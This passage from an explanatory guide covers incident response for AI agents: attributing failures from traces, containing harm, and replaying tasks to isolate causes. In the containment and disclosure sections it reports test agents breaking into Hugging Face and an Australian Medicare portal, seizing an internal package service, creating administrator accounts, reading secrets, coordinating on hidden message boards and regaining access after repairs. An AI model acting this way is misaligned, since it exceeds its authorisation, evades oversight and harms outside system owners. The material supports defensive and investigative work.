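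W3C's standard deliberately has no identity or policy fields. It forbids tracing products from putting personal or sensitive information in the text they pass between systems. It can link a policy decision to a tool call, but only if the policy service records the decision. Until the standards include such fields, teams can add their own to each span. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* takes this approach and proposes to carry delegation records over the existing tracing formats.

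### How much fuller records improve attribution

More detailed logs cost money, so it matters how much they help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* with a benchmark called TraceElephant. They ran three agent systems on public research, web and programming tasks and collected 380 traces, of which 220 ended in failure. A program placed between each system and its model saved every request and response.

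Three experienced developers then labelled each failure with the component responsible and the decisive step, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blamed that later step. Their independent labels agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

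The researchers gave a language model the traces and tools for browsing them, and removed parts of the record to see what each part contributed. The metadata included the agents' prompts, their tools and the system's code. The inputs were everything a component received before it acted.

| Record provided | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
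| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% gain in finding the step, which is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. With the full record, the model found the right step in about 67 of the 220 failures instead of 37, so it was still wrong about the step in seven cases out of ten. It also had the correct answer to each task, or the test results. Without that information, its accuracy with the full record fell to 59% for the component and 26% for the step.

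Losing the inputs reduced step accuracy more than losing the metadata did. A list of outputs shows the order of events but not what information each component had when it acted. If the refund agent's harness had cut the order number from the prompt, a reader who saw only the model's output might think the model had failed to use the number. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems. Chen and colleagues measured 8% accuracy there for decisive steps in the first third of the run and 52% for those in the last third.

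The main results used GPT-4o, which is old by late 2026 standards, and a stronger model might do better with either kind of record. The benchmark has no fields for credentials, scopes or policy decisions, and its labels cover only components inside the agent system. It is good evidence for saving inputs, but the reason to keep identity and policy records is faults like the refund agent's missing access.

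### Silent failures in one production system

A complete record helps only once someone knows there is a failure to investigate. Wu studied 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent that Wu owns and operates. The agent ran about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac, used eight model providers and sent its results to the user as messages. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, each incident included a period when something had failed but every automated indicator looked normal. These periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

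One incident began with a malformed character in some collected text. The character cut short a request, which the server rejected with a 400 error. A logging function then wrote the error message to the channel the program used for data, so the message entered a cache of news signals. The model's task was to find themes in those signals. Because the cache was full of error messages, the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest.

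Wu attributes this to the system and not the model, which did what it was trained to do with the text it received. The most important fix was to send log messages to a separate channel. A stricter investigator could also fault the model, since a careful one might have recognised the error messages as error messages. Either way, the saved input would have exposed the problem at once, whereas the finished digest looked like any other.

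A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of the silent failures in a system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks. Wu included an incident only if the automated indicators had missed it for a time, so the sample excludes any failure that a test caught immediately. That makes the 70% less surprising, but it still shows that reading the output finds failures that a large set of tests misses. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output.

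Wu also audited the first 15 incidents. Earlier checks would have fully prevented none (0%) and given a partial warning of two. The 0% has the same selection problem as the 70%, because a failure that the checks prevented would not have become an incident. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the relevant aspect of the system. Guards added afterwards would fully or largely block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases (87%). Wu calls this an 87% regression-blocking rate, but it is a judgement about past incidents, not a count of repeat failures stopped. Stronger evidence for the guards comes from a separate exercise with 16 deliberate faults, ten of them copied from known incidents. The guards caught all 16, but only after Wu repaired gaps that the exercise revealed.

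Some of the diagnostic tools were misleading. A backup failed for 60 days because macOS denied the scheduled job access to a disk. The same restriction applied to the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned nothing, and the system logged this as normal. The refund agent's missing access had the same effect. Wu's tools now record a denial separately from an empty result. Wu also recommends that every incident report state how long the failure went undetected and who noticed it.

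This evidence comes from one system, on one computer, with one unusually attentive owner. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also helped write the incident reports and draft the paper. Failures that nobody had noticed by June are missing. Wu has published the incident reports, so others can check the classifications. Wu does not claim that the percentages apply elsewhere. The mechanisms are more likely than the rates to recur in other systems, since any agent that saves text from one program and gives it to a model can repeat the false digest.

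### The privacy cost of detailed logs

The inputs that help most with diagnosis are also the most sensitive part of the record. A refund conversation may contain a name, an address and a complaint about a medical product. Full logging copies all of this into a system that engineers, and perhaps an outside monitoring company, can search.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, messages or model output unless a developer turns this on. The default protects customers, but a team that never changes it will lack the evidence that mattered most in TraceElephant. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then see the timing and structure of every task, but need separate permission to read a customer's messages. The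 conventions also allow software to save a call's content even when sampling discards its trace.

The harness can also log codes in place of private values, calculating each code from the order number and a secret key. If the code for the number in the customer's message differs from the code in the tool call, the model changed the number. If the codes were calculated without a key, anyone could work out the code for each of the 100,000 five-digit numbers and find the match. However, an investigator can see only that the two numbers differ, not that the model swapped two digits.

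Teams must also choose how long to keep the content. Wu's longest incident lasted 60 days, so a rule that deletes everything after 30 days would have destroyed the record of how it began. But keeping every conversation for months is hard to justify to customers. Teams can compromise by deleting conversations early and keeping versions, scopes, policy decisions and row counts longer, because these reveal many identity and policy faults and contain much less personal information. Wang advises teams to decide, before they turn on content collection, who may read the content, where it may go and how long to keep it.

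### Why a model's explanation is weaker evidence

After a failure, people often ask the agent what went wrong, as happened at Replit, but the model usually has no access to the account's rights, the row filters or the policy in force. If someone asked the refund agent why it had said order 70418 didn't exist, it could truthfully answer only that the search had returned nothing, and any reason it gave for the empty result would be a guess.

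The same component also produces the mistake and the explanation, so one fault can corrupt both. Wu's assistant reported receiving a task that nobody had given it, because the stray alert was still in its context. Weeks later, its advice about the security setting turned out to be relevant to the failed backup. This was a coincidence, because the model had no information about the backup problem. A correct explanation is therefore not evidence that the model had identified the cause.

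Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence than a later explanation, because the outcome or an accusing question could not have influenced it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system should record reasoning as it happens, since it cannot in general be faithfully reconstructed from saved program state. The recorded reasoning is still the model's own text, though, and it shows what the model wrote about an API result, not why the API returned it.

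A log is more trustworthy when a system other than the agent wrote it at the time of the event and the agent cannot edit it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* observes that conventional logging instead lets the party whose behaviour is in question write, store and display the record. One of Wu's jobs, for example, logged that a model had written the weekly review when the model call had failed and a simple script had filled in the text. For the refund agent, the harness's log is the best evidence of what the model received, and the order system's log is the best evidence of what the search did.

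The agent's explanation can still suggest where to look. Replit's agent said its queries had returned no results before it deleted the data. The database's query log could confirm or refute that, and the account's permissions at the time might explain the empty results.

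## Containing a failure before its cause is known

Collecting and comparing records can take days, and the agent may keep acting in the meantime. Containment means limiting the damage while the cause is unknown.

Suppose the shop's refund agent starts issuing refunds to customers who never asked for them. The model may be misreading messages, an outdated rule may be approving the refunds, the payment API may be repeating them, or somebody may have stolen the agent's credential. The team can stop the refunds without knowing which of these is true. In a post on its security blog, Microsoft advises responders to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. An AI system can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews one, and an investigation may never isolate a single defect.

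Stopping the agent also has a cost, so the decision depends on a comparison. Stopping is worthwhile if

pH > C

A team should stop the agent when pH > C, where p is the probability that the failure is real and continuing, H is the damage it would do during diagnosis, and C is the cost of stopping. If the agent pays 30 wrong refunds an hour at €40 each, they would total €3,600 over three hours of diagnosis. If staff could handle refunds by hand for an extra €300, the team should stop the agent whenever p is above about 8%. The rule can also favour letting the agent run, for example in a hospital where nobody is available to take over its work.

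In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had let a suspicious run continue after a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity in its research environment on June 27. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, which happened during later work, but it would probably have caused little disruption beyond a delayed test.

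OpenAI has since reversed the default and now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### The first hour

Responders should preserve the agent's state, stop further effects, check what has already changed and notify the people affected, in that order.

Restarting the agent can erase the conversation in its memory, its temporary files and its list of pending actions, even though it often makes the symptom disappear. If the next run succeeds after somebody changes the prompt, the new wording may have helped, or the model may simply have produced a different answer. If nobody saved the old prompt, the failed run can't be repeated.

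Suspending the agent's process is usually better than ending it, because a suspended process keeps its memory but can't act. The team can then copy the memory, the disk and any logs that will soon expire. If copying would take several minutes and money is leaving the account, the team should block the payments first.

On July 5, responders at OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service that distributes software packages. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that rebuilding the service also cleared an improvised message board that agents had been using to communicate. Without the preserved storage, the repair could have destroyed the main record of what the agents had told one another.

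Responders must do more than stop the agent to prevent further effects. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels its queued actions. If the refund agent has already placed fifty payments in the overnight batch, the bank will still receive them after the agent stops unless responders cancel them.

To check what has changed, the team should use the records of the systems the agent acted on, not the agent's own summary. Besides altered data, the team should look for new accounts and scheduled jobs, which can keep working after the agent stops. Early on July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. The team should also look for actions that were in progress when the agent was paused. A payment may have gone through even though the agent never received a reply, and the agent might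 send it again when restarted.

Notifying affected people early can help them protect themselves, and the first notice doesn't need to name the cause. Microsoft suggests telling them what the team knows, what it suspects and what it is doing about each.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | Who usually controls it | What it fails to stop | What else it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | The team that runs the harness, or sometimes the model provider | Queued actions, other agents, and anyone else who has its credential | Half-finished tasks and the service customers rely on |
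| Revoke its credential | The identity team | Access through other credentials or accounts, and tokens that some systems accept until they expire | Every other program that shares the credential |
| Tighten policy | The risk or security team that owns the rules | Actions on systems that do not consult the policy service | Legitimate requests that fall under the same rule |
| Disable an API route | The API's owner, often an outside vendor | The same action through another route | Every program and customer that uses the route |
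| Switch models | The team that runs the harness | Faults in the other layers, and bad data already in the agent's context | Prompts written for the old model, and attempts to reproduce the failure |

A model provider may also stop a customer's agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, and can flag them and end the conversation. A company whose agent suddenly stops should check for a flag before looking for an outage. A flag means only that somebody needs to review the agent's actions, and does not establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions.

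Switching models is the weakest of the five options when the cause is unknown. It fixes only faults in the model, and saved data may pass the old model's problems to the new one. Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On July 19, agents running another internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service using material left over from the earlier activity.

Pausing the refund agent before revoking its credential avoids two problems. If the agent is still running when the identity team revokes the credential, it may look for another way to get access, as the PocketOS agent did when its credential failed. It may also give customers false answers, as some of the agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested did after a denial.

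Teams need to combine controls because each one leaves something running. In a coordinated response, which some practitioners call a stitched response, they plan containment and repair together across the model, identity, policy and API systems. For the refund agent, the harness team would suspend the process, the payments team would hold the queue, and the identity team would then revoke the credential. One person would be in command so that nobody restored access while another team was still copying evidence.

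OpenAI's first response used only some of these controls. On July 5 and 6, it revoked credentials, blocked the affected routes and limited the requests agents could make. It restarted the evaluations on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness. In a much broader second response, which began on July 19, OpenAI stopped the evaluation, cut the environment's network access, removed the package service from it and shut down the family of models most involved. But it overlooked one version of the model, which it found and shut down on July 29.

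OpenAI reports no further break-in of this kind after the second response. That fits the case for coordination, but the second response was also far more drastic because it switched off almost everything, so one incident isn't enough to tell how much each change helped.

### Microsoft's three stages

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the work into three stages. In the first hour, responders reduce the harm by blocking inputs known to cause it, turning on content filters or restricting access. During the first 24 hours, they extend these measures to related cases, using software to search for similar patterns because people can't review the cases fast enough. Over the following days and weeks, they correct the source of the harm, for example by adjusting the model or the classifiers, which are programs that label content as harmful or harmless.

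For the refund agent, responders would hold all refunds in the first stage. In the second, they would search for similar payments to other customers and check other agents that use the same account or rules. In the third, they would make permanent repairs, such as giving the agent an account with fewer permissions.

Microsoft recommends having at least one containment action that a team can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting for the root cause. It also recommends written conditions for entering and leaving each stage, with a named owner. The scheme requires a lot of coordination, and Microsoft acknowledges that teams with immature incident management may not be able to sustain it. Microsoft presents the stages as its own practice and gives no figures comparing them with other methods.

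After each stage comes a watch period, in which the team keeps testing and monitoring the system under varied conditions. A single successful test proves little because the same prompt may produce a different output tomorrow. If a fault appears in a fraction q of runs, the chance that n independent runs all look clean is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 2% of runs, one test has a 98% chance of passing even if the repair did nothing. The team would need about 150 runs without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%, and those runs would have to resemble the ones that failed.

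An agent can also keep looking for ways around a repair. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt package service failed, so a test at that point would have suggested the repair worked. About 35 hours later, an attempt succeeded. A watch period helps only if somebody monitors for the right event, and OpenAI did not detect the renewed access at the time.

### Linking AI alerts to identity and cloud records

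An alert about a model's output rarely shows whether anything happened outside the conversation. In June 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for investigating its Copilot assistants and Azure AI services. According to TechInformed, investigators following it establish who used the system, when, which service was involved and what resources it touched, then check whether the alert fits the surrounding activity.

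An audit log records Copilot's activity, with the user, the time and the files or emails involved. Microsoft's security products supply the alerts, and Microsoft Sentinel collects the records in one place for investigators to search.

One search in the playbook starts from an alert that a credential appeared in a model's response. It looks for cloud deployment changes and requests to list access keys within one hour. If somebody listed keys soon after the alert, an intruder may already be using the exposed credential. The team must replace the credential even if the search finds nothing, because anyone who saw the response could use it later. An hour is a short window, given that OpenAI's agents shared exposed Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and began the main attack the next day.

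The playbook also warns against treating alerts as conclusions. A jailbreak flag marks a possible attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour are unusual enough to check, but a busy employee or an automated job could produce them.

Audit logs leave out the full text of prompts and responses, so investigators must retrieve it through separate tools. Some agents can also be used without signing in, so their records may not identify who used them. The playbook includes a search for these agents, which is best run before an incident.

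### Detection and attribution across two companies

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about the July break-in, and for several days neither knew that the other was investigating the same agents.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| July 5–7 | Responders repair the package service, and evaluations resume | |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack from the test environment | Agents enter production systems |
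| July 16 | | Publishes its disclosure, with the attacker unknown |
| July 17 | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data | |
| July 19 | An alert starts an investigation, and responders begin stopping the evaluation | |
| July 20 | Finds Hugging Face credentials and contacts the company | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| July 21 | Announces that its models were responsible | |
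| August 26 | Publishes its technical report | |

The published accounts agree on the dates of the main events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion over a weekend, which is consistent with July 11, a Saturday. OpenAI's two August accounts differ slightly on the date of the repair. The timeline in its post lists the rebuilt package service under July 8, while the event log in its technical report shows the service online on July 6.

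METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also appeared on August 26. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains in a summary that it covers July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI defined as in scope. About 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board that week. The investigation provides independent evidence about the agents' conduct, but it does not cover the June warning, the July 5 repair or the July 19 response.

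Hugging Face detected the attack first. Its monitoring software used a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together exposed the intrusion. The company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and had recognised that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it didn't know which model the system used or who ran it.

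In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to the technical report, the July 19 alert concerned only later activity against OpenAI's own systems, which had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the connection the next day, when responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face then confirmed that the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service had appeared in its own investigation. If OpenAI had contained the incident by deleting the files instead of preserving them, it might have taken longer to identify its own agents as the attackers.

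The response on July 19 was also slow by Microsoft's one-hour standard, if measured from the alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in OpenAI's cloud. A fixed time limit is meant for situations like this one, in which nobody at OpenAI yet knew how serious the activity was.

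OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying this incident, so it is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

### Misalignment or security incident

OpenAI uses "misalignment" broadly to mean behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. A security incident involves unauthorised access to a system or its data. The Hugging Face break-in was both, but companies often have separate teams and procedures for each, so how an event is labelled affects who hears about it.

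This may have happened inside OpenAI before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it was not allowed to. The leaders of the July 5 security response did not know the board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI has not published a full explanation, but it acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit traditional safety or security categories. It plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, and who may pause activity, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

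The label also affected what the public learned. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident within a day of making the connection. It told the package software's developer about the weaknesses and began notifying owners of other services where agents had used exposed credentials.

OpenAI handled another event that year differently. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that used public websites, mainly a dormant German wiki, to share answers during a research task. It reports that the activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI employees found out, probably because OpenAI intervened. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the episode publicly only after Reuters had written about it.

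The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* gives OpenAI's explanation that the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. This may describe the risk fairly, but it leaves out the effect on the wiki's owners and users, whose pages the agents had filled with posts.

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how it investigates and discloses such cases. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three disclosure tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular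 reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face incident would have been on the third track.

When an agent failure affects outsiders, a company has good reason to delay publishing a report, since it could reveal a weakness before the owner has fixed it. A private warning doesn't carry that risk. However the company labels the incident, it can decide whether to send a warning by checking whether an agent accessed or changed something that belongs to someone else. If so, the company should tell the owner immediately and can delay publication until the weakness is fixed.

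### The Services Australia delay

A system's owner most needs a warning when it hasn't noticed the failure itself. On June 18, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, learned of this from an email on September 10, 84 days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

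That period consists of two delays at OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released by the Australian government, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing past agent runs. OpenAI therefore took about 55 days to record the access, and at least another 29 to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation for the second delay, "validating and investigating the facts". By contrast, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found that company's credentials, before it had finished investigating.

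In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

More delays followed in Australia. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, rated the incident "low" in impact, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on September 19. When a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved the institute, its security chief replied that the initial effort had focused on the cyber incident. The Australian security response left out the AI specialists, much as the leaders of a security response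 at OpenAI had not received information about agents' behaviour.

Services Australia waited to confirm the weakness before containing it, so the portal stayed open for four days after staff had read the warning. Taking a public statistics site offline causes little disruption, which is a reason to do it at once. But the inbox also received hoaxes, and if the agency closed a service after every alarming email, any hoaxer could shut it down. Under the earlier rule, an unexpected email gave staff a low value of p. A telephone call from OpenAI's security team to its counterpart at the agency would have raised p within minutes.

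## Testing one layer at a time

After containment, the team can look for the cause. The refund agent's token covers only Spain and Portugal, and order 70418 is Irish, so the record already suggests one cause. But a record can contain several irregularities, some of which may not have affected the outcome. To find out which ones mattered, an investigator applies the but-for test by replaying the task and changing one layer at a time.

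She first writes down the result a correct system would have produced. Next she finds the first departure from it in the record and lists what could have caused it. She then replays the task in a safe copy of the system, changing one layer in each set of replays.

### From the record to a list of rival causes

One request to an agent can have several acceptable answers, as Huo and colleagues point out, so a test can't compare every reply with one fixed text. The refund agent passes if it finds the order and proposes a refund, or if it hands the case to a person, and it fails if it tells the customer that her order doesn't exist. The investigator should set these criteria before the first replay, because it is easy afterwards to count a polite, plausible denial as a success.

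She finds the first departure by reading forward from the customer's message until she reaches an entry that a correct system would not have produced. In the refund agent's record, that entry is the order system's empty list, which came before the model's false reply.

This reading is still only a hypothesis, because a step can look wrong without affecting the outcome. Shen and colleagues restarted coding agents from steps that other models had labelled as the first mistake, and found that the chance of success did not drop at 66% of those steps.

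The list of rival causes is useful only if each one predicts a different test result.

| Suspected cause | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| The model denies orders too readily | Another model fails much less often with the same search results |
| The search has a wrong parameter | A hand-checked search finds the order under the agent's own account |
| The account lacks access | The same search finds the order under an account that can read Irish orders |
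| A policy hides the right tool | The tool list changes when an engineer removes the rule |

More than one suspected cause can be correct. *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026) describes an alert at Microsoft that an agent for investigating outages was reusing less cached text in its model calls. The agent itself examined two explanations separately, a badly designed alert and a real decline. Requests to the Claude Haiku model averaged about 180 tokens, far below the 4,096 needed for caching, so the alert should have excluded them. But reuse for Claude Opus had fallen from about 70% to 48% in a week because a code change had reordered the prompt. A team that stopped at the first explanation would have dismissed the alert.

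### Building a safe copy

A replay of the refund task must not issue a real refund. Microsoft's *Implement agent replay for production debugging*, a training page, recommends a "replay mode" flag that the agent's code checks before any action that affects outside systems. It also recommends separate servers and accounts that cannot write to production databases. The restricted accounts are the stronger protection, because a developer can forget to add the flag check to a tool.

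The copy needs the same model version, prompt, tools and rules, and the data as they were at the time of the failure. Microsoft stores a hash of each prompt, a short code calculated from its text, so an engineer can tell whether the prompt has changed since. If somebody edited it three times, she can replay the task with each version to find the edit that introduced the fault.

The first set of replays should leave every layer unchanged. This control shows how often the failure recurs without a repair, and it is the baseline for every later result.

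### What each replay can rule out

**Recorded tool responses.** The harness gives the model the saved empty list instead of calling the order system. If the model again denies that the order exists, the saved response is enough to produce the failure. The investigator then edits that response to include the order. If the model now proposes the refund, she can rule out that it would have denied the order regardless of the search result. Neither replay explains why the order system returned an empty list.

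The saved response has to be the one that caused the failure. To protect customers' data, Microsoft suggests using synthetic records with the same structure as the originals, and its sample code answers every order lookup with a made-up order marked as delivered. In the refund case, that would replace the empty list with an order and hide the failure.

Recordings also leave out the identity layer. According to Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent*, its tool removes authorisation headers before it saves a session. This keeps credentials out of shared files, but it also means a replay can't test them.

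**Direct API calls.** An engineer sends the recorded search directly to the order system with the agent's credential, without using the model. If the list is still empty, that result doesn't require the model or the harness. She then repeats the call with an account that can read Irish orders. If the order appears, the difference comes from the account or a rule tied to it. If the list stays empty, the API or its data is the more likely cause, and the differential probe can test the parameters.

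If responders revoked the agent's credential during containment, a call that uses it should return a 401, which is a different failure from the one under investigation. In that case, the identity team should issue a temporary credential with exactly the old scopes, for use only in the copy.

**Policy re-evaluation.** The engineer resubmits the recorded request to the policy service without executing it, first under the policy version in force at the time and then under the current one. She must supply the facts the rule used, such as the refund amount and the agent's role on that day. If the old version allows the request, she can rule out a policy block on that call. She must also re-evaluate the rules that chose the agent's tools, because if they hid a tool from the agent, there will be no refused request to test.

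**Model substitution** gives another model the same prompt, tools and responses. If the second model fails as often, the cause isn't peculiar to the first model, though both may share a weakness. If the second model fails less often, the choice of model matters, but the second model may be compensating for a fault elsewhere.

The harness has to stay the same during this test. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks under one harness and 34% under another. For another model, o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points. An investigator who switches to a rival company's agent product changes both the model and the harness and can't tell which one made the difference.

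### The refund diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop replays the refund task 20 times in each condition and counts the runs in which the agent tells the customer that her order doesn't exist.

| Condition | False denials in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original system | 18 |
| Another model | 17 |
| Corrected API parameters | 18 |
| Read-only identity that can see the region | 1 |

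In the two original runs without a false denial, the agent passed the case to a person. Replacing the model's search with a hand-checked one made no difference, which is evidence that a mistyped order number was not the cause. The new identity cut false denials from 18 to 1.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the identity made no difference. The two groups together contain 40 runs and 19 failures. If the failures fell into the groups by chance, the probability that k of them landed in the original group would be

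P(k) = C(20, k) × C(20, 19 − k) / C(40, 19)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The observed split has k = 18, for which the top of the fraction is 190 × 20 = 3,800. The only more uneven split in that direction, k = 19, gives 20 × 1 = 20. The bottom is 131,282,408,400. Splits in the other direction are equally likely, so the two-sided result is

p = 2 × 3,820 / 131,282,408,400 ≈ 0.00000006

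A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 17 million experiments, which is not the same as the probability that the identity didn't cause the failures. The size of the repair's effect is a separate figure, the fall from 90% to 5%, or 85 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58 to 93.

The test also doesn't show which property of the new identity mattered. Unlike the old identity, the new one can read Irish orders and can't issue refunds. Another 20 replays with a read-only identity limited to Spain and Portugal would separate the two changes. If the agent again fails about 18 times, access to Irish orders made the difference.

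The comparison between models is much less conclusive. Two equally good models might produce 17 and 18 failures, but the confidence interval runs from 27 points better for the second model to 17 points worse. The model swap rules out that the second model would have solved the problem, but there could still be a moderate difference between the two.

The shop should also read the one run that failed under the new identity. If the model mistyped the number in that run, the shop has a second, rarer fault. One failure in 20 runs is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, so the shop doesn't yet know how often customers would still receive a false denial after the repair.

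### How many replays are enough

A failure that recurs in 90% of runs is easy to study. For a rarer one, the calculation for clean runs in a watch period applies to replays too. If the failure appears in 5% of runs, the chance that 20 independent replays all miss it is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the investigator needs enough runs n that 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05:

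n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

She therefore needs 59 replays. The same calculation gives the figures for other rates.

| True failure rate | Chance that 20 replays miss it | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

A team needs far fewer runs to see a failure once than to measure a change in its rate. If a repair halves a 5% failure rate, the team would need about 900 runs with the repair and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

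Starting a replay closer to the failure can reduce the number of runs needed. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures in systems of several cooperating agents. The same failure recurred in 68% of attempts when they restarted the task from the beginning, and in 81% when they restored the recorded steps up to the suspected fault and ran the system live from there. The difference was about 10 percentage points when the recording covered only two or three steps and 26 points when it covered nine or more. But a replay can't test a cause that arose before its starting point, so it must start before the suspected fault.

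These calculations assume independent runs. Twenty replays that all read the same cached search result are closer to one test of the search than to 20.

### When two layers both contribute

The refund agent's account caused the empty list, but the false reply also depended on how the order system reported the result and how the model interpreted it. A crossed design tests every pairing of the options, so it can show effects that appear only in combination.

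Suppose the shop leaves the account without access to Irish orders and tests the same two models with two versions of the API response, a plain empty list and an empty list marked "filtered by permission". The invented counts below show the false statements in 40 runs of each combination of model and response.

| | Plain empty list | Marked list | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36 (90%) | 6 (15%) | 75 points |
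| Second model | 30 (75%) | 2 (5%) | 70 points |
| Difference between models | 15 points | 10 points | |

The marker has by far the larger effect. It lowers the rate of false statements by an average of 72.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62 to 83. The second model lowers it by an average of 12.5 points, with an interval of about 2 to 23. So the choice of model probably matters too, though the earlier comparison, with 20 runs of each, was too small to show it. The shop would need about 100 runs of each model to have a good chance of detecting a 15-point difference with the plain list alone.

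The two average effects add up to 85 points, the whole fall from the worst cell (90%) to the best (5%). Each average is a Shapley value, which is a factor's contribution averaged over every possible order of making the changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this method to the steps in an agent's run. When a failure needs two bad steps, each passes the but-for test, so their separate effects add up to about twice the total. In a simulated failure of this kind, Shah's method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps, against a true total of 0.91.

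The remaining question is whether the marker works better with one model than the other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, measure this with an interaction residual, the part of a result that the separate averages don't explain:

Δ = v(m,h) − v(m) − v(h) + v

They use it for pairs of models and harnesses, but it works equally well for models and API responses. In the refund case, v(m,h) is the failure rate in one cell, v(m) and v(h) are the averages for that model and that response, and v is the average of all four cells. For the original model with the plain list, Δ = 90 − 52.5 − 82.5 + 46.25 = 1.25 points. The marker and the model therefore act almost independently here, although 40 runs per cell are too few to reliably detect a moderate interaction.

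A result for one pairing of model and harness may not carry over when a team changes either part. Zhang and colleagues ran 52,168 tests, most of which paired four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, and the ranking of the harnesses changed from model to model. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) crosses two sizes of one open model with three harnesses and a set of tool faults, and concludes in its title that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance".

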